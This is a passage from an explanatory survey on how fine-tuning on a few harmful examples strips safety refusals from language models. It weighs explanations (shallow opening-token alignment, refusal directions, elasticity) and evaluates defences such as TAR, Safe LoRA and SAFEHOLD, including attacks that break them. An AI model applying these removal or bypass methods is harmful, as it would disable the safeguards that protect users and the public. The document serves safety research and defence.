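| 3 | −1.18 | 23.6% | 0.76 |
| 4 | −0.41 | 39.8% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 54.7% | 0.45 |

After five steps the chance is about 55%, and after ten it would be 84%. The small Llama 2 model also complied with half of the test requests after five steps, but that resemblance comes from the choice of starting point and step size, so it isn't evidence for anything.

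The last column shows that an example has the greatest effect on $z$ when the model assigns it almost no probability, and that the effect shrinks as the probability rises. At $z=-4$ the model already refuses nearly everything, so another example refusal lowers $z$ by only 0.018. Moving from −4 to −5 takes about 95 refusals, and a single compliant example then cancels them. Qi and colleagues were struck that developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety, while a hundred or fewer undid the work. If real models behave at all like this one, much of the developers' data adds little because the model already refuses.

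The toy example also shows how compliance can spread. Because one $z$ covers every request, five steps of training on fraud raise the chance of complying with a malware request to 55% as well. If each request had its own $z$, that chance would stay at 1.8%.

Real models lie between these extremes, but the experiments put them surprisingly close to the shared setting. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a coding model separately on three sets of 300 harmful examples, two about code and one general. The general set did the most damage on all three tests of malicious coding, and the model trained on it complied with up to 98.5% of requests.

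In Wang and colleagues' experiments with harmless data, the shared setting changed little when the model could use a shortcut. The toy model has no shortcut because only $z$ can change.

### The first few words of an answer

Chat models of this period usually refused in the same few words. On the 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's chat version began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that safety training acts mostly on these opening tokens.

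To test the idea, they collected a harmful answer to each instruction from an altered GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then moved through each answer one token at a time and compared what the chat model and its base model would write next:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$. This is the same divergence as in the RLHF penalty. For both Llama and Gemma, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. So once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

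They also gave base models the opening words of a refusal and let the models write the rest. The table shows the share of harmful answers, with the range across five openings.

| Model | No opening supplied | Refusal opening supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 68.6% | 2.1% to 16.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, chat | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B, base | 85.4% | 1.0% to 14.1% |
| Gemma-7B, chat | 2.1% | 0% |

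The base models had no safety training, but they behaved much more safely when their answers began with a few words of refusal. People who begin by declining usually go on to decline, and a model can learn that pattern from ordinary text. A developer can therefore get most of the safe behaviour just by making the model likely to open with a refusal. A harmful opening had the opposite effect on the Llama chat model, which went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

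Ordinary safety training encourages this shortcut. The people who write example refusals don't begin them halfway through a harmful answer. During RLHF, once the chat model's own answers nearly always open with a refusal, there are few harmful continuations left to penalise. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is a product:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer is the probability of the answer's first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose both are 0.9 at first, so the product is 0.81. If safety training lowers only the first probability, to 0.001, the product falls to 0.0009. Fine-tuning then has to restore only that first probability.

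The researchers observed this when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The loss and gradients were largest at the first few tokens, as the toy example would suggest, because the compliant answers differed most there from what the model would normally write. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Limiting how far training could shift the model's predictions for the opening tokens prevented most of this damage. This is evidence that those tokens matter, and it is the basis of a defence discussed in the next section.

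Harmful fine-tuning changes more than the first words of an answer. In *No, of Course I Can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) set the first words of a Llama 3 chat model's answers and measured how often harmful content followed.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Begins with a refusal when left alone | Harmful after a refusal opening | Harmful after another opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 90.7% | 3.7% | 87.0% |
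| After harmful fine-tuning | 3.7% | 78.0% | 97.3% |

Before fine-tuning, whether an answer was harmful depended almost entirely on its opening. Afterwards, even answers forced to begin with a refusal usually turned harmful, so the training had also changed how the model continued its answers. After two kinds of fine-tuning without openly harmful data, only 3% and 5% of answers forced to begin with a refusal turned harmful, so in those cases the opening does explain nearly all the damage. Kazdan and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can also make a model harmful while it still begins most answers by refusing.

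Tian and colleagues observed something similar in a coding model they had fine-tuned on harmful data. In 83 of 110 tests, its answer began with a refusal and then became harmful. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2 to return to refusing after a harmful opening, which extended the effect of safety training well into the answer. Harmful fine-tuning still broke the model, though in several cases less thoroughly, so shallow safety training makes the damage quicker but does not fully explain it.

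### A small part of the network

Another possibility is that refusal depends on a small part of the network, which a little training can disturb. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that about 3% of the weights in Llama 2-Chat mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. When they divided the weight matrices into ranks, components of the kind that LoRA adds, the figure was about 2.5%.

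With these parts removed, the model answered over 90% of harmful requests without a stock refusal phrase, up from zero. Its average accuracy on six ordinary benchmarks changed little. Refusal and general ability are therefore largely separable, which helps explain why an altered model stays capable. Although the parts are a small share of the model, 3% of 7 billion weights is still about 200 million.

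The researchers then tested whether fine-tuning removes safety training by changing this part of the network. If it did, freezing the part while training the rest should protect the model. Freezing it helped only when fine-tuning changed the model slightly, and harmful fine-tuning otherwise still succeeded. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways around the old safety mechanism. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety training is fragile because it occupies so little of the network, since fine-tuning doesn't have to damage the mechanism if it can bypass it.

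A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal in the chat models they studied depended on a single direction among these activations. This direction looks rather like the toy example's $z$.

Later research suggests that refusal is more complicated than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work from 2025 that found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including refusals on safety grounds and those where the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear. Each set had its own direction, and several components of refusal remained after the researchers removed one. However, strengthening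 any of the directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The paper attributes this to a common core of internal features, with other features shaping the style of particular refusals. A common core would help compliance spread from one subject to another.

Harmful fine-tuning also appears to leave traces across many parts of a model. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. They sorted the heads by whether each concentrated its attention on one token more strongly in harmful answers or in refusals. As they raised the harmful share of the training data from zero to half, the number of heads in the first group rose from 553 to 580 under one protective training method. This net change of 27 is modest and doesn't identify the heads responsible,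 but hundreds of heads in each group behaved differently on harmful answers and refusals, which fits poorly with the idea of one small, self-contained safety mechanism.

### Forgetting, and the pull of pretraining

Neural networks often lose an earlier skill when they learn a new one, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Qi and colleagues suggested that this is one reason fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety. They also suggested that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, so training a model only to be helpful makes it less safe.

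Harmful examples directly contradict what safety training taught. Forgetting alone is a weak explanation for the loss of refusals, because the model loses them within a few steps while keeping its knowledge of history and most of its mathematics. Fraser and colleagues' test with a model's own answers showed that further training in itself does not cause most of the damage.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a more specific kind of forgetting. They argue that models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Their theory treats a language model as a compressed version of its training data. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. They compare this to springs joined end to end:

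$$F\propto |\mathcal{D}_i|\cdot\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{P}_{p_\theta}\,\|\,\mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{D}_i}\big)$$

$F$ is the force, which is the same on every spring. $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$ and corresponds to a spring's stiffness. The last term is the change in distance between the model's output and that dataset. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times larger than the safety data, a disturbance would move the model about 10,000 times further from the safety data than from the pretraining data.

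The theory's main weakness is that it describes a model trained on all the datasets together. Developers train in stages, and the latest stage affects the model more than its size would suggest. Otherwise safety training, which is tiny compared with pretraining, could hardly have changed the model.

In one experiment, the researchers trained base models on a dataset in three parts and saved a copy after each part. They then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Training towards an earlier copy gave a lower training loss than training towards a later one in all 27 comparisons, across three base models and three datasets. On the safety dataset, however, the loss was only 0.3% to 17% lower, which is far too small a difference to explain why a hundred examples can undo training on thousands.

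In another experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started with better safety scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The toy example predicts the faster fall, because a model that starts with a lower $z$ gets a larger push. It doesn't predict the worse final scores, because a model that starts out less likely to comply always stays less likely to. The worse final scores are therefore the strongest evidence that surprise alone doesn't explain the effect.

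The initial fall was also faster in larger models, across three sizes of Qwen from 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The same was true of versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, that had received more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adopts the theory and extends it to individual training examples. But Ji and colleagues acknowledge that, because of the cost, they did not test elasticity across a model's whole development. They also trained their models on example answers and did not use RLHF, so the training was simpler than the safety training of a commercial chat model.

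Harmful fine-tuning also probably does not return a model to its pretrained state. In experiments by Qi, Panda and colleagues, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, while the chat model did so for about 88% after harmful fine-tuning. The chat model's rate was higher probably because it could still follow instructions well.

### What a model still represents after it stops refusing

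Most of the evidence suggests that an altered model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but that this no longer leads it to refuse. The other possibility is that it complies because it no longer distinguishes them.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined the activations of three chat models at two points. At the end of the user's request, the activations clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to refuse a harmless request or comply with a harmful one. At the end of the formatting markers that follow the request, they clustered mainly by whether the model would refuse.

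To check that these were two different signals, the researchers followed harmless requests with a question about whether the request could cause harm, then strengthened one signal or the other. The model tended to answer yes when they strengthened the harmfulness signal and no when they strengthened the refusal signal, though "No" was both the correct answer and the word that would begin a refusal. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness signal barely changed.

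Tian and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests using only a model's activations, before and after fine-tuning each of three models on 300 harmful examples. In the later layers, the classifier scored above 0.97 both times, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Yet the fine-tuned models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests on a separate test.

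They note that they trained a new classifier for each version of a model, so the result shows that the information is still available, not that the original safety mechanism is unchanged. A classifier might also rely partly on wording or subject matter, which any competent language model has to represent. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) likewise found that harmful intent was easy to detect before a model began its answer, with scores above 0.9. But the detector in its training method reads the original model's activations, so it can't show what remains in an altered model.

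These results suggest that fine-tuning changes how a model responds to harmful requests much more than its ability to recognise them. Keeping that ability doesn't make the altered model safe if recognising harm no longer affects its answers.

### Does safety training make only "surface-level changes"?

Ji and colleagues write that current methods "merely perform superficial alignment", and Zhao and colleagues call refusal signals "surface-level". These descriptions are fair if they mean that safety training leaves harmful knowledge in the model, as the base-model results and the preserved benchmark scores both suggest.

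The claim about the opening words is less secure. Llama 2 and Gemma fit it well, but how far into an answer safety training reaches depends on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard way of training on preferred and rejected answers with one that presents the material in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, both methods suppressed the tokens, by an average of 3.3 per token for the standard method and 9.0 for the staged one on the paper's measure.

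Some activity relevant to safety does happen deeper in an answer and in the network, so the phrase can mislead. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signs of harmfulness became clearer as a harmful answer went on, although researchers could read them easily only when they inserted a marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Some of that signal may come from pretraining, since a model can recognise a description of a crime without safety training, but developers can still use it.

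More thorough safety training would help only a little in the toy example, although "surface-level" also implies that it would solve the problem. Suppose a developer trained the model until $z$ was −8, which would make it about fifty times less likely to comply than at −4. Fine-tuning would then need nine steps instead of five to reach a 55% chance of compliance.

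## Can a model be made to resist it?

Whether a defence can work depends largely on who runs the training. A provider with a fine-tuning service chooses the training procedure, so a hostile customer controls little beyond the data. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that the publisher of an open-weight model has no such control. Any protection for such a model has to be in the weights, which the attacker can change.

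Defences can act during pretraining, before release, during fine-tuning or after it. Someone who wants a harmful model won't run a defence that acts during or after fine-tuning, so those methods help only providers and honest users.

### Training a model to withstand an attack

Ordinary safety training doesn't account for what later training might do to the model. Vaccine, a 2024 method, instead trains the model to keep its internal representations stable when they are disturbed. Representation noising makes the model's representations of harmful text look random, which should leave less information for an attacker to use. Neither has done well in other researchers' tests. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) found that representation noising did not withstand its attacks, and Vaccine made almost no difference in a comparison described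 below.

Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a more direct method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Like Henderson and colleagues' self-destructing models, it uses meta-learning. The developer simulates an attacker's training, then adjusts the model so that this training fails:

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as training to refuse.
2. The training program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for several steps, as an attacker would.
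3. It measures how unsafe the altered copy has become.
4. It calculates how to change the original model so that the same attack would produce a safer copy, and makes a small change of that kind.
5. It repeats the process with other simulated attacks, and checks the original model on ordinary text so that it stays useful.

In slightly simplified notation, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)$$

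Here $\theta$ is the weights the developer will release, $a$ is an attack in a set $\mathcal{A}$, and $a(\theta)$ is the weights after that attack. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is large when the attacked copy is unsafe, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$ is large when the released model predicts ordinary text badly or its activations have moved far from their starting values. The two $\lambda$s weight these terms. The objective has two levels because the attacker's training happens inside the defender's.

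Doing the fourth step exactly would mean tracing how every weight affects the whole simulated attack, which is impractical in a large model. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift, $a(\theta)=\theta+\delta$, so it can calculate which change would make the attacked copy safer and apply that change to the original.

The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$ turned out to matter a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had tried to make the attacker's own loss as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues did the same, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker recovered. To protect against the recovery of dangerous knowledge, they instead rewarded the attacked copy for high entropy:

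$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when it considers every token equally likely. If a model has four possible answers and gives each a probability of 0.25, the entropy is about 1.39, and the model is guessing. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed throughout its training. For refusals, the researchers rewarded the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

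TAR differs from training a model to refuse more firmly. In the toy example from the previous section, a lower $z$ delayed the attacker by only a few steps, because every compliant example still raised $z$. TAR looks for weights from which training on such examples does not lead to compliance.

The researchers tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of which they had not used in training. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. They report that TAR's safeguards survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps and were far more resistant than 12 other safeguards at a similar level of general ability.

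However, the test was not entirely independent of the method. The researchers had added some of the attacks because those attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR, so they developed the final version knowing it would be tested against them. They also considered only attackers who fine-tune the model with limited computing power, for example enough for about 500 steps. They reasoned that someone who could afford a large share of the cost of pretraining could build an unprotected model anyway.

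### Protecting a model while a provider trains it

A provider can change the fine-tuning procedure. For example, Qi, Panda and colleagues limited how much fine-tuning could change the opening tokens of an answer, while leaving the rest free to adapt to the customer's task.

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, correct the customer's update to the weights. They apply the correction once training has finished, although later papers class the method as protection during fine-tuning. For each layer, they subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's:

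$$V=W_{\text{chat}}-W_{\text{base}}$$

$V$ records what instruction tuning and safety training changed. The researchers use it to project the customer's update $\Delta W$, which means keeping mainly the part that lies along the changes in $V$:

$$\Delta W_{\text{projected}}=\frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}\,\Delta W$$

where $\lVert V\rVert_F$ measures the overall size of $V$. If the projected update points in a very different direction from the original one, they use the projected version for that layer. This needs no extra data or training.

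After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 95.76% of harmful requests without a stock refusal phrase. With Safe LoRA, it answered 3.03%, the same rate as the original model. But the data contained nothing worth learning and the researchers corrected every layer, so the provider could have achieved the same result by discarding the customer's update.

Fine-tuning on a mixture of 100 harmful examples and 1,000 dialogue summaries is a better test, because the model has something useful to learn. The model answered 45.45% of harmful requests without a defence and 8.79% with Safe LoRA. With Safe LoRA, it scored 49.79% on summarising dialogues, slightly below the 50.66% without the defence but well above its original 34%. On Llama 3 8B, Safe LoRA lowered the rate of harmful requests answered from 20.61% to 10.30%, while adding a few examples of safe answers to the customer's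 data lowered it to 8.48%. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method might find a way around it.

In November 2026 Tian and colleagues published SAFEHOLD, which gives the model a short safety lesson with every training step. Before training starts, the provider picks eight harmful requests and records how likely the original model is to begin its answer to each with any given token. Training then minimises

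$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}+0.6\cdot\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,q_i)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}$ is the ordinary loss on the customer's examples. For request $i$, $q_i$ is the recorded set of probabilities and $p_i$ is the current set, so the middle term penalises changes to how the model begins its reply. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$ is small when the model gives a high probability to every token of a complete refusal. The provider doesn't have to work out which of the customer's examples are harmful.

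Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five open-weight models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on 300 harmful examples for 600 steps. They measured how often the models complied with requests for malicious code on three benchmarks. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as compliance. The table gives averages across all five models and three benchmarks.

| Defence | When it acts | How it works | Compliance |
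|---|---|---|---|
| None, before fine-tuning | – | – | 52.03% |
| None, after fine-tuning | – | – | 95.08% |
| Vaccine | Before | Makes representations more stable | 93.92% |
| SafeMERGE | After | Merges some layers with those of a safe model | 82.75% |
| SBR | During | Keeps activations near the output close to the original's | 73.06% |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | During and after | Absorbs harmful changes, then adds a separately trained refusal module | 49.82% |
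| LiSA | During | Alternates the customer's training with safety training | 47.37% |
| SAFEHOLD | During | Preserves the opening and teaches a full refusal | 23.05% |

SAFEHOLD left the models safer than they had been before the attack. This was possible because the original models already complied with half of the harmful requests, so the defence added safety training as well as preserving it. Protection varied widely between models. Depending on the benchmark, a Llama model with 3 billion weights complied with 6% to 16% of requests, and a Mistral model complied with 32% to 45%.

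The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Preserving only the first token's probabilities left average compliance at 71.91%, and also teaching the first token of a refusal lowered it to 61.68%. Teaching the complete refusal instead lowered it to 23.05%. Protecting only the very start of an answer is therefore not enough, at least for these models. The experiment did not directly test Qi, Panda and colleagues' defence, which covers several opening tokens.

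The defended models rarely refused harmless requests and wrote working code slightly more often than the originals. But the training data in these experiments was entirely harmful, so the results don't show how well an honest customer's model would learn its task. The results were also sensitive to the balance between the terms. For one model, halving the weight on the refusal term raised compliance from about 35% to 70%, and doubling the weight raised it to 59%. The experiments also didn't include an attacker who designs the data to get around this defence.

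### Repairing a model afterwards

Many companies download models that strangers have fine-tuned, often without knowing what data the strangers used. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) describes a repair for such models that requires no training. The researchers, at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, compare the original chat model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They turn the difference into a small file that strengthens the fine-tuned model's tendency to refuse. The same file fits any model descended from that chat model.

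They tested the patch on eight public models related to Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, using 15 benchmarks. Scores in the table are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Average score | Original chat model | Eight related models | The same eight, patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 |
| Refusing help with cyber-attacks | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| Answering harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
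| Knowledge and reasoning | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

On average, the patch more than restored the lost safety, but the patched models still complied with about four in ten harmful requests. The loss looks larger than it was because one of the eight models was Meta's base model, which had no refusals to lose. Without that model, the average loss on harmful requests falls from 4.9 points to about 3.1.

The repair had worse side effects on larger models. Among four versions of a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, the score for refusing harmful requests rose by 5.6 points, but the score for answering harmless ones fell by 7.6. The measurements are also rough, since the three language models that judged the answers all agreed on only 22.4% of them. Relying on one judge could turn the safety gain on small models into a loss. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the patch resists an attacker who adapts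 to it or has access to the weights. They also warn that people could misuse such files to weaken refusals, and plan to release them in stages.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All these methods except one use of TAR leave the model's harmful knowledge in place and try to control when the model uses it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) instead propose filtering the pretraining data so that an open-weight model never learns the dangerous material. A classifier finds the documents to leave out, and the developer pretrains the model on the rest.

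If a model never learned the answers, removing its refusals is not enough. The attacker also has to find the missing material and teach it to the model, which requires more data, more training and some understanding of the subject.

*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the biggest advance in tamper resistance so far. The post compares safeguards by how many steps of harmful fine-tuning they survive before the dangerous ability returns. Refusal training lasts a few steps, and TAR lasts hundreds on a model with 8 billion weights.

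Filtering training data suits specialised subjects such as the production of biological weapons, where a developer can identify the relevant documents and most users won't miss them. It works much less well for scams, insults or propaganda, which a model can write using ordinary knowledge of language and people. Some harmful text is also useful, for example in teaching a model to detect hate speech. Developers have to filter the data before they train the model, and a model that never learned a subject can still work with documents that a user gives it.

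### How the defences fared when others tested them

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined defences meant to survive changes to a model's weights. The team, from Princeton and Google, included several people who had written the October 2023 paper on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their case studies found ways such defences fail, and they cautioned against relying on them too heavily in their current state. They recommended that researchers limit their claims to a well-defined attacker and test those claims rigorously. A publisher can't limit real attackers to that definition, so a defence can perform as its paper claims and still fail in use.

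In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested TAR and SEAM, a 2025 method that causes harmful fine-tuning to damage the model's general abilities. They used simple, well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers before the attacks and after the most successful one.

| Benchmark | Ordinary safety training | SEAM | TAR |
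|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 86% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 28% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 99% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 98% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 38% |

Neither defence stopped the attacks, which required no training. SEAM did little better than ordinary safety training on two of the three benchmarks. TAR resisted them much better, but its apparent success on HarmBench is doubtful because another table in the paper reports a 77% success rate for what should be the same attack.

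The comparison is somewhat harsh on the defences. Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions of both, and counted an attack as successful if any of up to 96 variants worked on a request. TAR's inventors had also said that they were defending only against fine-tuning. But an attacker can use methods that a model doesn't resist, and try as many variants as time allows. Both defences also generally made the model worse at following ordinary instructions. The researchers' own additional training reduced the attacks' success by only 10% to 20%.

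### Is it worth raising the attacker's cost?

Defenders can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Qi, Wei and colleagues accept that durable safeguards could in principle make an attack harder, even if the attacker has the weights. A person acting on impulse may give up if removing refusals takes a week of skilled work instead of a few minutes. Tamirisa and colleagues add that developers have a legal duty to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, so they may be liable if they release a model that anyone can easily adapt for dangerous uses.

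The argument is sound, but removal is so cheap that the increase in cost would have to be very large. A hundredfold increase would raise the cost of Volkov's work on Llama 3 70B from $2.50 to $250, which most people could still afford. The forum post adds that attackers need less skill if a capable AI model can help with the engineering, so tamper resistance becomes largely a matter of how much they must spend.

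Once one skilled person has removed the refusals from an open-weight model and published the result, as happened with Llama 3, anyone can download it. A defence therefore has to deter the most capable person who is willing to share the altered model, and making removal harder for everyone else achieves little. A defence could still delay the altered model's release, which may be valuable if others use the time to prepare for what the model can do.

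### What works today

A provider that runs the fine-tuning can prevent much of the damage to safety training. SAFEHOLD and Safe LoRA substantially reduced compliance with harmful requests in their inventors' tests. A provider can combine such a method with screening of the training data and a safety test of the finished model. The evidence comes mainly from models with 8 billion weights or fewer and from attackers who did not adapt to the defence, so the provider still needs to monitor how customers use the fine-tuned model.

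No method has yet been shown to keep refusals in place in an open-weight model against a determined attacker. TAR slows some attacks. Filtering the pretraining data is more promising for a few specialised dangers, but the developer has to decide on it before training the model. A publisher can also use *The Safety Gap Toolkit* to measure what a model can do with its safeguards removed, and use the results to decide whether to release it.

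## Did frontier developers change what they do because of it?

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Before the release, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. They removed its refusals and then trained it further in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Outsiders had removed Llama 2-Chat's refusals in October 2023 with far fewer resources than OpenAI had.

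It is harder to show that outside researchers' work led developers to change their practices. OpenAI was already screening customers' training data before the October papers appeared. According to Wallace and colleagues, Google and Meta still estimated harm in their 2024 reports on their open-weight models by testing how often the released model refused.

### Why a small budget was enough

For the October experiments, Qi and colleagues needed no more access than an ordinary customer had. Meta had already published the weights of a chat model, along with a guide that, as Qi's team notes, suggested fine-tuning it for custom products. OpenAI had just opened its fine-tuning service.

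LoRA and reduced precision let Lermen and colleagues fine-tune the largest Llama model, which has 70 billion weights, on a single GPU. Full training normally keeps four numbers in memory for every weight: the weight itself, the direction in which to adjust it, and two running averages that steady the adjustments. At full precision, that comes to about a terabyte for a model this size, enough to fill more than a dozen of the large GPUs in common use at the time. LoRA needs the last three numbers only for the small matrices it adds.

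The size of the effect mattered as much as the price. When a model complies with a share $p$ of $n$ test requests, the uncertainty that comes from using a limited number of requests is roughly

$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 88.8% on 330 requests, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. The rate had risen by 87 points, so even 30 requests, with a standard error of 5.8 points, would have been enough to detect the change. By contrast, researchers would need about 6,500 requests per model for a good chance of distinguishing a 20% compliance rate from a 22% one.

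A cheap test of this kind can show whether a model refuses, but not whether it could help someone make a weapon. To measure that, researchers need specialists to write the questions and enough training to bring out whatever ability the model has. Wallace and colleagues had 12 biologists with doctorates take one of their tests to find out how well people do on it.

### Who had a reason to publish

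OpenAI and Meta published nothing on the subject in 2023, but we can infer little from this about what they knew, because they had much less to gain from publishing than outside researchers did. Academics build careers on surprising results, and the Palisade researchers wanted to influence policy. By publishing, OpenAI would have drawn attention to a weakness in a service it had launched in August 2023, and Meta would have undercut its argument that safety training made open release responsible.

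A company has more reason to publish when the result is reassuring. The 2025 study supported OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. If the fine-tuned model had been too dangerous, OpenAI could have delayed the release without saying why. Published worst-case studies are therefore likely to be the ones with reassuring results, even if companies are honest in everything they publish.

### Changes before 2025

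After hearing from Zhan and colleagues in 2023, OpenAI added a filter to its fine-tuning service. This was a narrow change, and the first to follow directly from outside work.

In a March 2024 comment to the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which had asked for views on open-weight models, OpenAI (2024) argued that developers assessing an open release should test "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning. It said it already did some testing of this kind, and gave as an example its study of whether GPT-4 could help people create biological threats.

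OpenAI also acknowledged in the comment that a developer who publishes weights may be unable to rely on safeguards around the model. It thought this had limited consequences at the time because it did not rate even its best models as especially risky.

OpenAI wanted developers to assess catastrophic risks only for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create, and thought these assessments would unreasonably burden smaller projects. Most of the models whose safety training outsiders had removed in October 2023 would have been exempt, including the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, which Gade and colleagues estimated had cost little more than half a million dollars to pretrain.

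Google and Meta both released open-weight models in 2024, so they had an early opportunity to apply the October findings. Wallace and colleagues cite the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples of a common flaw: the developers evaluated the models as released, but a determined attacker would alter them first. The two companies may have tested altered versions without reporting it.

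### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, access to specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. That is at least 5,000 times what Lermen and colleagues had spent on each model. The attacker could not afford to build a comparable model from scratch, but could do a great deal of extra training. The researchers worked on a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models OpenAI was about to release.

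OpenAI's researchers first removed the model's refusals. They used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests, whereas the October 2023 teams had trained their models on example answers. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. This confirmed the October result on a model that OpenAI had trained with its latest safety methods.

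The second step was to increase the model's dangerous abilities. For biology, the researchers trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions, some of which required finding errors they had planted in laboratory protocols. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text.

They then asked whether the result reached the High level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI can release a closed model at this level if it adds enough safeguards, and it had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in July 2025. Such safeguards offer much less reassurance for an open-weight model, so the abilities of the altered version matter more.

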